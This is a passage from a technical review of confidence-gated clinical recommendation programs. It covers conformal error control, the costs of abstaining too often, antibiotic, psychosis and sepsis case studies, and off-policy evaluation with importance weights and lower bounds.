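An "error" in step 5 is therefore a large disagreement between two networks, whether or not the dose was harmful or differed from what the doctor gave. If both networks assign a dangerous dose a probability of 0.9 and assign the same probabilities to the other doses, κ is zero, and accepting the dangerous dose counts as correct.

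The reverse can happen too. Suppose the first network gives three doses probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both networks give the first dose the highest probability, and κ is 0.12. Accepting that dose is an error if c is 0.1 but not if c is 0.2.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for choosing c, and their results depend heavily on c. With c at 0.1, the gate accepted almost none of the reliable recommendations until the error budget reached about 70%. With a looser cutoff, it accepted nearly all of them at a budget of 10%. A clinic could therefore meet almost any budget by relaxing the definition of an error.

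It's also unclear why this needs a statistical guarantee. Conformal selection is designed for facts not yet known, such as whether a molecule will turn out to be active. Both networks compute their probabilities from the patient's record, so a hospital could calculate κ directly for each new patient and accept only those below c, which would prevent all errors of this kind. Shen and colleagues instead fit a regression that predicts κ and control the errors in that prediction.

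They write that limiting the false discovery rate lets clinicians trust that the share of incorrect recommendations stays bounded. The theorem doesn't support that, because it bounds only the share of recommendations with a large κ. Disagreement between the networks may well be a useful warning. In a sample of 10 patients who survived and 10 who died, average uncertainty stayed low for the survivors and rose over time for those who died. That is evidence that κ tracks how sick a patient is, but not that it tracks whether the recommended dose is wrong.

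The paper also reports reductions in estimated mortality of 0.39 in MIMIC-III and 0.46 in MIMIC-IV. It defines the reduction as the difference between two death rates, but only 12% and 16% of the patients died, so the figures are presumably relative reductions. Because they come from another network's predictions for the whole cohort, they can't show whether the recommendations that meet the confidence threshold are better than those withheld.

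### Making the error about treatment benefit

Conformal selection can define an error more meaningfully if the data come from a randomised trial. Jin and Candès describe a trial that aims to find treated patients who would have done at least as well without the treatment, so that they can stop early. The untreated patients serve as calibration cases because their outcomes without treatment are known. The method compares each treated patient's actual outcome with the outcome predicted for that patient without treatment. An error is the selection of a patient who was benefiting from the treatment.

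Nobody can observe that error for a particular patient, but the method limits how often it happens. This works because patients were randomly assigned to get the drug or not, so the untreated patients are a fair sample of what would have happened to the treated ones without it. In ordinary records, doctors choose who gets the drug, and confounding such as the unrecorded exercise in the earlier example could make the drug seem to help people it doesn't.

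### Repeated decisions

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the cases is equally probable, so the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients. A clinic that picks calibration patients at random from the people it treats this year might come close to meeting this requirement for a single decision, but treatment usually involves many decisions.

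Visits by the same patient tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of visits by different patients. Suppose that the program is confidently wrong at every visit for one patient in ten, and that the 99 calibration cases are 11 visits from each of nine patients. There is a 39% chance that none of the nine is a patient for whom the program is wrong. The calibration data would then contain no confident errors, and every confident recommendation would get a p-value of 0.01, even though 10% of new patients would get bad advice at every visit. If the 99 cases came from 99 different patients, the chance of including none of these patients would be about 0.003%.

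Shen and colleagues keep each patient's data in only one part of the split, so the model isn't tested on patients it has already seen. This split doesn't make one patient's successive four-hour periods independent of each other. The rising uncertainty in the patients who died also suggests that later periods differ from earlier ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also has a practical problem, because it needs the whole batch before it can accept anyone, and a doctor can't wait for 49 more patients. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) deals with cases that arrive one at a time, and it distinguishes the error rate over the whole period from the error rate at a given moment. If a gate accepts the same number of cases each month and makes no errors for nine months, its average error rate is only 5% even if half the cases it accepts in the tenth month are errors. The paper therefore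 also studies the chance of an error in an accepted case, given everything that has happened so far.

### Treatment changes the next case

The gate's decisions make later cases differ from the calibration data. Suppose the woman starts the SGLT2 inhibitor and comes back with an HbA1c of 7.1%. Most earlier patients at 7.1% reached that level on metformin alone. Some of them had milder diabetes than she does, and the program's error rate for them may not apply to her. The more often the system departs from past practice, the more such patients there will be.

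Showing doctors the recommendations that pass the threshold can also change which ones count as right. If a recommendation counts as right when it matches the doctor's prescription, new calibration data could show fewer errors even if the program had not improved, because a doctor who sees the recommendation first may be more likely to agree with it. Doctors prescribe without seeing the withheld recommendations, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

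For such shifts, Shen and colleagues suggest *weighted* conformal methods, which give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. The weighting can correct for a clinic that now sees older patients, provided the calibration data include enough older people, but not for the new laboratory in the HbA1c example, where the same recorded value has a different meaning.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* states that its models cover a single stage of treatment and leave out sequences of treatments, limits on staff capacity, and clinicians' overrides. A clinic that wants a guarantee today could restrict the gate to one decision per patient, such as the first change of medication, and calibrate it on that same decision in recent patients who were treated without the program's advice. For the woman's later visits, the clinic would need to calibrate again on patients who had already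 followed the program's earlier recommendations, and there are no such patients when the program is first introduced.

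## What does it cost to abstain too often in a clinic?

The cost formula needs a value for r, the cost of passing a case to a clinician. A clinic that underestimates r will set its threshold too high and defer too often.

When the program abstains needlessly, the patient may get a worse treatment than it would have recommended, or get the right one later, and a clinician has to spend time on the case. Doctors may stop looking at the program if it seldom recommends anything. It may also abstain more often for some groups of patients than for others.

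Researchers can sometimes estimate the benefit lost by abstaining from past records. Delay, workload and disuse appear only once a clinic uses the confidence threshold, so many claims about them still rest on argument.

### Withheld antibiotic recommendations

Usually nobody can observe whether a withheld recommendation would have helped. Urinary tract infections are an exception, because a laboratory can test the bacteria against several antibiotics, including ones the patient never took. The results take days, so doctors have to prescribe before they see them.

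In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used 15,806 samples from women with uncomplicated infections at two Boston hospitals to study policies for choosing among four antibiotics. The aim was to pick an effective drug while avoiding the two second-line drugs, which kill a broader range of bacteria but promote resistance if doctors overuse them. In the test data from 2014 to 2016, doctors chose an ineffective drug in 11.9% of cases and a second-line drug in 33.6%. For one policy that decided every case, the rates were 10.7% and 0.9%.

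The researchers then gave the policy an option to defer. The policy received a reward of 0.92 for choosing an effective drug and another 0.08 for avoiding a second-line drug. If it deferred, it received the reward for the doctor's actual choice, plus a bonus. Larger bonuses led to more deferral.

Once the policy deferred more than about 40% of cases, its advantage over doctors in the cases it still decided grew as it deferred more. The last two columns of this table show that advantage multiplied by the share of cases the policy decided.

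| Share deferred | Fewer ineffective drugs, per 100 decided cases | Fewer second-line drugs, per 100 decided cases | Fewer ineffective drugs, per 1,000 cases overall | Fewer second-line drugs, per 1,000 cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 | 20 | 11 | 110 |
| 85% | 3.1 | 29 | 5 | 44 |

Each recommendation became more valuable, but the total benefit fell by more than half. Reporting only the results for decided cases would make the stricter policy look better.

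The stricter policy could still be the right choice if interruptions do enough harm. Per 1,000 cases, it makes 400 fewer recommendations, but doctors prescribe about 6 more ineffective drugs and 66 more second-line ones. With the weights of 0.92 and 0.08, the stricter policy is worthwhile only if avoiding about 33 interruptions is worth at least as much as preventing one ineffective prescription.

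The largest bonus for deferring that Boominathan and colleagues tried, 0.10, seems too high. Replacing an unnecessary second-line drug with an effective first-line one gains only 0.08, so the policy would score higher by deferring even if it were certain the doctor was about to make that mistake.

These figures rest on the assumption that doctors follow every recommendation. They also reflect prescribing and resistance patterns from a decade ago, so they are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for predicting its size today.

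### Four levels of caution in psychosis

*Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) predicted whether the symptoms of patients with a first episode of psychosis would be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. The data came from a trial in which everyone started on the antipsychotic amisulpride. The program combined each predicted probability with an estimate of its uncertainty and sorted the result into one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" to "definite remission".

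The researchers then measured accuracy as psychiatrists ignored more of the doubtful categories, in six scenarios that differed in how much of the patient's history the program had. Over the four levels of caution, the median share of patients with a usable prediction fell from 100% to 90%, 48% and 16%, while median accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, 86% and 95%.

The next table shows one scenario, in which remission at week four was predicted for 371 patients using data from the start of treatment and the first week. The counts are calculated from the published coverage and accuracy.

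| Predictions used | Right, per 100 patients | Wrong | No prediction | Accuracy of the predictions just dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 31 | 0 | |
| All but the least certain category | 66 | 24 | 10 | about 33% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 46 | 7 | 47 | 53% |
| Only "definite" | 17 | 1 | 82 | 82% |

The first two steps lost little, because the predictions they dropped were no better than a coin toss. They also made the tool more useful. Without a gate, it was about as accurate as predicting remission for everyone, since about 67% of these patients went into remission.

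The last step is much harder to justify because it removes about 29 right predictions to avoid 6 wrong ones. That makes sense only if psychiatrists working without the program are right about more than 82% of those patients, or if a wrong prediction does far more harm than a missing one. Van Opstal and colleagues didn't measure how well psychiatrists predict remission, so the data can't show which level is best.

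The program also predicts an outcome, not which drug would work best. All the accuracy figures come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the program on part of one trial and tested it on the rest. The ten-week scenarios had only 72 patients, so their "definite" predictions covered roughly 11 to 15 people.

### Patients who drop out of the count

Abstention can improve reported accuracy without helping any more patients. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained programs to detect sepsis from routine blood tests. They used records of 5,344 patients from Italian hospitals and took the training data from an emergency department in Palermo. Each program reported sepsis if its score was at least 0.75, reported no sepsis if it was below 0.25, and abstained in between.

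The table gives results for the quarter of the Palermo patients held back for testing. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that a program detects.

| Program | Coverage | Sensitivity without → with abstention | Sepsis alerts that were right, without → with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 90% → 90% | 43% → 51% |
| Support vector machine | 98% | 86% → 81% | 59% → 62% |
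| Random forest | 92% | 81% → 86% | 57% → 71% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 86% → 85% | 32% → 67% |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 86% → 90% | 60% → 72% |

With abstention, every program still gave an answer for more than 90% of patients, and more of its sepsis alerts were right. But the sensitivity with abstention includes only patients who got an answer, so it leaves out any patient with sepsis for whom the program abstained. These results may therefore understate the harm of abstaining.

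A simpler rule from the same study illustrates this. It uses the neutrophil count and monocyte distribution width, which measures how much one type of white blood cell varies in size. The rule abstains when the width is in a middle range and the neutrophil count is high. The published percentages imply 21 patients with sepsis in the test set. The rule detected 17, missed 1 and abstained on 3. Its sensitivity is 81% (17/21) if all 21 patients are counted and 94% (17/18) if the abstentions are excluded.

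The other three may get treatment as quickly as the 17 if the abstention prompts a doctor to order more tests. If nobody reacts to the blank result, the effect is the same as a missed case. Campagner and colleagues worked with past records, so they couldn't observe which would happen.

Coverage also varied between hospitals. With the same cutoff of 0.75, the random forest made predictions for 92% of the Palermo test patients but only 50% to 70% of patients in three of the five other cohorts. A hospital that planned its staffing around the Palermo figure could have about four to six times as many abstentions as it expected.

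### Delay

Campagner and colleagues describe sepsis as an emergency in which prompt treatment can reduce deaths, so there is good reason to worry about delay. But they didn't measure how long a patient waits after the program abstains.

The length of that wait depends mostly on what happens after the program abstains. If the woman with diabetes is already with her doctor, the doctor can decide without delay. But if the program reviews records overnight and sends uncertain cases to a clinician's inbox, she may wait days for a decision that the program could have suggested immediately.

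Delay can also rise much faster than the number of deferrals. Suppose a clinic's system handles 20 cases an hour, and one clinician reviews the deferred cases in an average of five minutes each, or 12 an hour. A standard queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If a cases arrive for review each hour, the average wait before a review starts is then

wait in hours = a / (12 · (12 − a))

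| Share deferred | Cases for review per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 45% | 9 | 15 minutes |
| 55% | 11 | 55 minutes |
| 60% | 12 | keeps growing |

In this invented clinic, raising the deferral rate from 30% to 45% adds ten minutes of delay, but raising it another ten percentage points adds forty. A small increase in the confidence threshold could therefore turn a minor delay into a serious one. In the cost formula r is fixed, but here it rises with every deferral, because each additional deferred case also delays the patients behind it.

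Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, comment on Quicker, a language-model system that drafts recommendations for clinical guidelines. They argue that a system that abstains too readily could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care, so they want evaluators to count valid recommendations withheld as well as recommendations issued on weak evidence.

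Zhang and Fu also distinguish weak medical evidence from low confidence in a program's reading of it. Quicker could have high confidence in its reading of trials that are inconclusive. Zhang and Fu suggest deferring when confidence in the reading is low, not merely because the evidence is weak. This could prevent some pointless deferrals, since a reviewer can correct a misread trial but can't make an inconclusive one conclusive. A guideline panel would still have to weigh benefits, harms and costs. Zhang and Fu didn't have access to Quicker, and they call their proposals hypotheses.

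### Clinicians' workload

Whether abstention adds to clinicians' work depends on who would otherwise make the decision. In the antibiotic study, the doctor always prescribes and the program only offers advice, so each abstention removes an interruption. Boominathan and colleagues give this as a reason to abstain more, because doctors who get too many computer alerts start to ignore them (alert fatigue).

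If the program prescribes by itself, someone has to review each case where it abstains, so a higher threshold increases the workload instead of reducing it. A clinic that moves from advice to automatic prescribing would need to recalculate its threshold, even if the program's accuracy stayed the same.

Reviewing a case can also make a clinician responsible for it, so a clinic that counts only the minutes spent on reviews will probably underestimate the burden on its clinicians. LaRocco and colleagues described a patient who had a serious drug reaction after an AI agent prescribed a new drug, and asked survey respondents to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. When a clinician had reviewed and agreed with the prescription, respondents held that clinician slightly more responsible if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. The difference was only 0.16 points, and the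 comparison was exploratory. But liability was the main concern in the written comments, and one respondent thought clinicians should be paid for taking it on.

None of these studies measured how long a deferred case takes. Zhang and Fu acknowledge that their safeguards would add work for reviewers. Quicker can draft a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes, but checking the draft would use up some of the time saved.

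### A tool that seldom gives advice

A gate can be so strict that a clinic gains almost nothing from installing it. In the MIMIC-IV hospital data, for example, a threshold of 0.8 gave 3% coverage. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 such patients a day would get about three recommendations in a five-day week.

Doctors might plausibly stop checking a tool that often abstains, and then miss the few recommendations it did give. It is also plausible that, as Boominathan and colleagues suggest, doctors would be more likely to use recommendations if they were fewer and better targeted. A clinic could find out by recording how often doctors open and follow recommendations at different thresholds, but these studies don't provide that kind of evidence for either claim.

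The extreme case is a gate that never accepts anything. Liu (2026) gives an example in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a non-clinical preprint about reinforcement learners on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Liu recorded what trained agents did in each kind of situation and turned their behaviour into rules. A rule's confidence was the share of times the agent had taken the rule's action in that situation.

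In a pilot with a confidence cutoff of 0.90, so few rules qualified that the system used its fallback for every test decision. Elsewhere, the preprint reports low coverage, 0.4% and 7%, for two agents' rules at the same cutoff, so the exact figure may depend on the setup. After the pilot, Liu lowered the cutoff to 0.70 and required at least eight records per rule.

The same could happen with a clinical gate that required 90% agreement among past prescriptions. If doctors reasonably split 60–40 between two good drugs, collecting more records would never bring either drug to 90%. The problem would be easy to miss, because patients would still receive treatment through the fallback and overall results could look normal. A clinic should therefore monitor coverage separately from outcomes.

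### The sickest patients

A rule with a low average abstention rate can still abstain often for seriously ill patients. The sepsis rule described above abstained for 10% of all patients but 14% of those with sepsis. That difference comes from three people, so it could easily be due to chance.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, give better evidence that uncertainty can rise with severity. They trained a program on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Each hour it chose among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and an ensemble of networks measured its uncertainty.

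In two representative patients, the program's uncertainty rose as the patient who died deteriorated, and was much lower for the survivor. On average across patients, uncertainty was also higher for those who died and rose as death approached, while for survivors it fell as they got closer to leaving intensive care.

Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute this partly to how rare such states are in the data. The program gave 89% of states a value of at least 5, on a scale where survival earned 15 points and death −15. Patients with sepsis can also deteriorate for many reasons, so the records of very ill patients may not resemble each other much.

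The system in the study lowers a treatment's score when the networks are uncertain about it, and combines this with a model of what clinicians usually do. The study didn't test a gate, but a gate with a fixed limit on the same uncertainty would abstain more often as patients got worse.

A gate that required a wide margin between the values of the treatments might instead abstain mostly for stable patients. The program gave all the treatments similar values for these patients, since it could correct a poor choice an hour later. For the patient who died, the values spread apart as the patient deteriorated, and the program increasingly favoured vasopressors. The choice of confidence score could therefore determine whether the sickest patients get recommendations.

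Recommendations for the sickest patients could do more good because the choice of treatment matters more, but they could also do more harm. Near death, the program recommended vasopressors much more consistently than clinicians gave them. Clinicians used them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Some of that difference may reflect families' decisions to stop intensive treatment, which the program's records didn't include. It would be right to withhold the recommendation for patients whose families had made that decision.

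Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their policy would produce better outcomes than clinicians. Their results show how abstention could be concentrated among the sickest patients, but do not show that those patients would be worse off.

### Groups with fewer records

A gate can also treat two groups differently when a drug works equally well in both. Suppose that in both a majority and a minority group, 60% of patients reach their target on the usual drug and 70% on a new one. The clinic has 900 records from the majority and 100 from the minority, with half of each group on each drug, and it analyses the groups separately. The observed rates match the true ones.

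| Group | Records | Probability that the new drug is no better | Gate at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | under 0.001 | accept |
| Minority | 100 | about 0.15 | defer |

Patients in the minority group would miss a treatment that works just as well for them. They would lose even more if their doctors also had little experience with similar patients, because the confidence threshold would send them to a weaker fallback.

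The remedies have drawbacks. Combining the two groups in one analysis would provide enough records but hide a real difference in how the drug works. A more lenient threshold for the minority would equalise coverage, but more of the accepted recommendations in that group would probably be wrong. Collecting more records from the minority avoids both problems but takes time. In the meantime, the clinic could use the cost formula to set each group's threshold based on how accurate the fallback is for that group, instead of aiming for equal coverage.

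This harm is inferred from statistics and hasn't been measured. Boominathan, Campagner, van Opstal and their colleagues don't compare abstention rates by sex or ethnicity, and some of the data would be too sparse to do so. In the psychosis trial, 386 of the 446 patients who started were white. Only seven of the 93 who entered the second phase were not white, which is too few to reliably estimate a difference in abstention.

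### The case for caution

Abstaining too often is still much safer than prescribing carelessly. The woman with diabetes can often catch up after starting an SGLT2 inhibitor three months late, but kidney damage from the wrong drug can be permanent. Nanayakkara and colleagues make a similar point about sepsis, where the wrong treatment can do irreversible harm to a critically ill patient.

This supports stricter thresholds for irreversible actions, provided the fallback is useful. In the sepsis program's estimates, giving no treatment was consistently the worst choice for the sickest patients. For these patients, defaulting to no treatment would therefore be dangerous, but deferring to a doctor at the bedside could be sensible.

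A competent clinician is often available, and may know things that the records leave out. Showing that clinician an unreliable recommendation can also do harm. LaRocco and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. They argue that this is most damaging when the program has data on few similar patients, because its advice then rests on little evidence.

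Their survey suggests that prescribers want this kind of caution. Of the 136 people who answered the online questionnaire, three-quarters were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work.

- The majority who would not permit AI agents to prescribe without escalating low-confidence cases was 67.4%.
- On a five-point scale comparing safety with an agent that never escalates, respondents gave an agent with calibrated escalation an average of 3.7 and one with uncalibrated escalation 2.1.
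- Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting the threshold. Another 59.5% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body.
- When the program had seen few similar patients, the preference for no recommendation over a list of competing options was fairly narrow, at 46.9% to 36.9%.

The second result means respondents considered a badly calibrated gate worse than no gate. Such a gate still sends some cases for review, but it could be worse than none if clinicians trusted it and checked the remaining prescriptions less carefully.

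Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the answers probably lean negative because the topic is polarising. Respondents also didn't have to choose between more escalations and shorter waits, so we can't tell from the survey how much abstention they would accept in practice.

In a written comment, one respondent worried that clinicians who no longer sign off refill requests would lose track of how often patients come in and when they are due for follow-up. If reviewing a routine refill sometimes reveals that nobody has seen the patient for a year, the review is useful even when the program's recommendation was right. The cost formula can easily miss this benefit. Subtracting it from r would justify a somewhat higher threshold for refills than the time spent on reviews alone would suggest.

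## How can a gated recommender be evaluated before it treats patients?

Before a clinic uses a gated program, it can estimate from old records how well patients would do with it. This is an example of *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy produced.

The evaluation of a gated program should cover the combined policy, which follows the program's choice where the gate accepts it and the clinician's choice everywhere else. Zhao similarly requires that uncertainty change what the system does, such as whether it recommends, defers or collects more information. Many studies quantify uncertainty without specifying how it would change the system's actions. If researchers put an interval around every recommendation but evaluate a policy that follows all of the recommendations, they haven't evaluated a gate.

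### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator:

estimated value = (1/N) Σ wₙ · Gₙ

wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gₙ is the return of patient n, π is the policy under evaluation, β is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over all the patient's treatment steps. If patients always get the recommendations that the gate accepts, each step has one of three ratios:

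- 1/β if the gate accepts and the clinician chose the recommended treatment.
- 0 if the gate accepts and the clinician chose something else. The whole record then drops out.
- 1 if the gate defers, because the clinician decides under both policies.

Suppose there are 10,000 records with 10 steps each, and clinicians chose the recommended action 30% of the time at every step, independently.

| Steps the gate accepts | Records expected to count | Weight of each |
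|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 169,000 |
| 5 | 24 | 412 |
| 2 | 900 | 11 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 |

Abstention makes evaluation much easier, because without a gate there would probably be no record that matches the policy's recommendations. However, a policy that differs less from usual care also has less room to improve on it.

*State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. It leaves out the ratio in states where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. This adds no bias if researchers know which states those are, but they usually have to estimate that from the data. With a gate, they know exactly where the program defers.

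The clinic has to estimate β from the records at accepted steps, but not at deferred steps, where β cancels. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating β from the data being evaluated often gave more accurate results than using the true probabilities. If clinicians choose a drug 30% of the time in general but happened to choose it 33% of the time in these records, dividing by 0.33 corrects for the excess.

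### If clinicians change their behaviour

The ratio of 1 assumes that clinicians handle deferred cases as they did in the records. A doctor who knows that the program abstained might order more tests, and one with a long queue of deferred cases might decide faster. The old records reflect neither change, so the estimate would miss both.

Doctors can also reject recommendations that the gate accepts. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore advice, so treatment follows a joint policy of human and program. Suppose doctors used to choose the recommended action 30% of the time. With the program, they follow a displayed recommendation 60% of the time and otherwise choose as before. The probability of the recommended action is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The ratio of new to old probability is 2.4 if the recorded action matches the recommendation and 0.4 if it doesn't,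 so no record gets zero weight.

Researchers often do something similar artificially by giving the actions that a policy rejects a small combined probability, such as 1% (Tang and Wiens, 2021, *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Using a plausible adherence rate instead would be more informative, because it describes what might happen in a clinic. Doctors probably won't reject advice at the same rate for every patient, so the study should try several rates and patterns of rejection.

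### How many patients count?

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on a learned sepsis policy without a gate. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. Even for a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, the number was 167. Those 25 or so patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group.

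One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the patients who had received neither were less sick. Nanayakkara and colleagues also warn that when a policy withholds treatment from critically ill patients, the estimate gives almost no weight to the records of those who died, which makes the policy's value misleadingly high. They chose not to use statistical off-policy evaluation. A gate that deferred critically ill patients to clinicians would keep their deaths in the estimate.

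*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to criticism of a well-known sepsis program, acknowledges that little can be inferred when the program and the clinician differ, regardless of which was right. This is a problem because a program can improve on clinicians only where it disagrees with them.

Counting non-zero weights can still overstate the evidence if the weights are very unequal. A common measure of the *effective sample size* is

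(Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

If 900 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 3.6. That one patient's outcome largely determines the result.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This adds some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

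Researchers can also estimate a policy's value from a model of how patients respond to treatment. Gottesman and colleagues' model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although perfect survival with an average length of stay would have a value of only about 50. *Doubly robust* estimators combine such a model with importance weights, but their estimates can still be too high when the model's are. In Tang and Wiens's comparison on a sepsis task, *fitted Q evaluation*, which learns the Q-values of the finished policy, ranked candidate policies best but required a lot of computation.

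*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), on intensive-care treatment, reports results from two weighted estimators and a doubly robust one. Zhao recommends using at least two families of estimator where feasible, but warns that agreement between them is little evidence that their shared assumptions hold. The estimators could all be wrong in the same direction if the records leave out how sick patients were.

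### Lower bounds

A high estimate isn't enough to justify using a policy, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues. A clinic also needs a lower bound that is correct with a chosen level of confidence. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare several such bounds. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the simplest one holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

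value ≥ average of wₙGₙ − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

where b is the largest possible weighted return. In the example with 10,000 records, a gate that accepts two steps has b = 11. For δ = 0.05 the subtraction is 0.14, so an estimate of 0.70 gives a lower bound of 0.56. Without a gate b is about 169,000 and the subtraction is about 2,070, which makes the bound useless.

The bound loosens if the gate accepts actions that clinicians rarely chose. Two such actions, each chosen 1% of the time, would give a weight of 10,000. A clinic could limit this by accepting only actions that clinicians chose at least 10% of the time in similar patients, which would cap the weight for two accepted steps at 100.

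Thomas and colleagues tighten the bound by capping large weighted returns. Capping can only lower the expected value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. They use one-twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. On 100,000 simulated attempts to drive an underpowered car up a hill, the average weighted return was 0.191. Their method gave a lower bound of 0.154, while the simple formula gave −5,831,000.

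The clinic mainly wants to know whether the gated program improves on usual care. It can estimate the difference directly as

gain = (1/N) Σ (wₙ − 1) · Gₙ

If the gate defers at every step of a patient's treatment, that patient has a weight of 1 and adds exactly zero to the estimated gain. Chance differences in these patients' outcomes therefore don't affect the estimate.

### Choosing τ on separate records

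A clinic might estimate the gate's value at ten thresholds and pick the best. If none of the ten gates is better than usual care, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will still appear better than usual care by about 0.03 on average. Gates with similar thresholds make many of the same decisions, so the real bias would be smaller but would still favour the program.

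Lower bounds have the same problem. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh explain that testing two policies on the same data, each with an error rate of δ, can produce a total error rate of 2δ. They therefore use one-fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy and test only that candidate on the rest. For a gate, the candidate should include τ, and the clinic shouldn't adjust τ after seeing the test result.

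A clinic that tests several thresholds can require stronger evidence for each. Sawarni and colleagues divide δ by the number of policies. With five policies and δ = 0.05, the estimated gain must be at least 2.33 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.64 for a single policy. *CSPI-MT* (2024) develops a method of this kind for policies defined by a cutoff. It reports detecting policies that beat the baseline more often than existing methods, while keeping errors to the desired rate.

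### Loop diuretics

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a policy that often defers. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove excess fluid, which can relieve shortness of breath. The study used 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed extra oxygen in the first 24 hours, and the analysis covered at most the first eight days of each stay. Each day, the policy chose whether to give a loop diuretic. The reward was 100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if they died.

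Their method, PROP-RL, works as follows:

1. Split the 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group similar patient-days into states. The final version had 60.
3. Estimate how often clinicians gave the drug in each state.
4. Learn policies that avoid rare or uncertain actions, and defer to clinicians in states where neither choice makes much difference to the outcome.
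5. Choose all the settings, including the cutoff for deferring, by weighted importance sampling on the validation sets.
6. Retrain on all the 2015–2018 data and evaluate the final policy on 6,805 stays from 2019.

The rule in step 4 gates recommendations by importance, not confidence. The final policy deferred in 36 states and recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22. In the other two states, it always recommended the drug, while clinicians gave it about 35% of the time. The policy made a recommendation on about 41% of patient-days and would have changed the treatment on about 7%.

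| 2019 patients | Mortality with clinicians | Estimated mortality with the policy | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two disputed states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

Both reductions amount to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from the second group. The evidence for the whole cohort is borderline because its interval just includes zero, although a one-sided test gave p = 0.03. The comparison in the second group is also complicated because earlier treatment can affect whether a patient enters a disputed state, so the policy might have produced a somewhat different group.

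Without the option to defer, every policy's effective sample size fell below 10% of the validation set, so the researchers couldn't evaluate any of them reliably. This fits the arithmetic above. The records couldn't support an estimate of the deferred recommendations' value, so the result doesn't show whether those recommendations were harmful.

Lee and colleagues also checked that estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy matched the true rate of 6.2%. This check seems uninformative, because the effective sample size for the clinicians' policy was the full 6,805. That implies every patient had the same weight, so the two figures had to agree even if clinicians had changed their habits by 2019.

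Patients in the disputed states were slightly older and had mild kidney impairment, which could explain why doctors hesitated. If doctors withheld the drug for reasons the 60 states don't capture, the estimated benefit could be too large. Other estimators gave similar results but share this weakness. Lee and colleagues call retrospective evaluation a preliminary step and say the policy needs prospective validation.

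### What a study should report

Zhao proposes an *evidence card*, a structured record of what a study established and under which assumptions. It includes confidence intervals, effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, and the policies rejected during development. For a gated program, a study should also report:

- **Coverage**, as a share of both decisions and patients. A gate that accepts 5% of daily decisions could still affect a third of patients.
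- **Selective accuracy or value.** If "right" only means agreeing with the doctor, accuracy can't show an improvement on the doctor. The estimated gain in accepted cases is more useful.
- **Calibration of accepted cases**, measured against an observable event. Including deferred cases can hide errors above τ.
- **Results by patient group**, including how often the gate defers each group. Zhao notes that these estimates need intervals too, because similar but noisy results aren't evidence of equal benefit.
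- **Outcomes of deferred cases**, including how long patients waited and what treatment they got.

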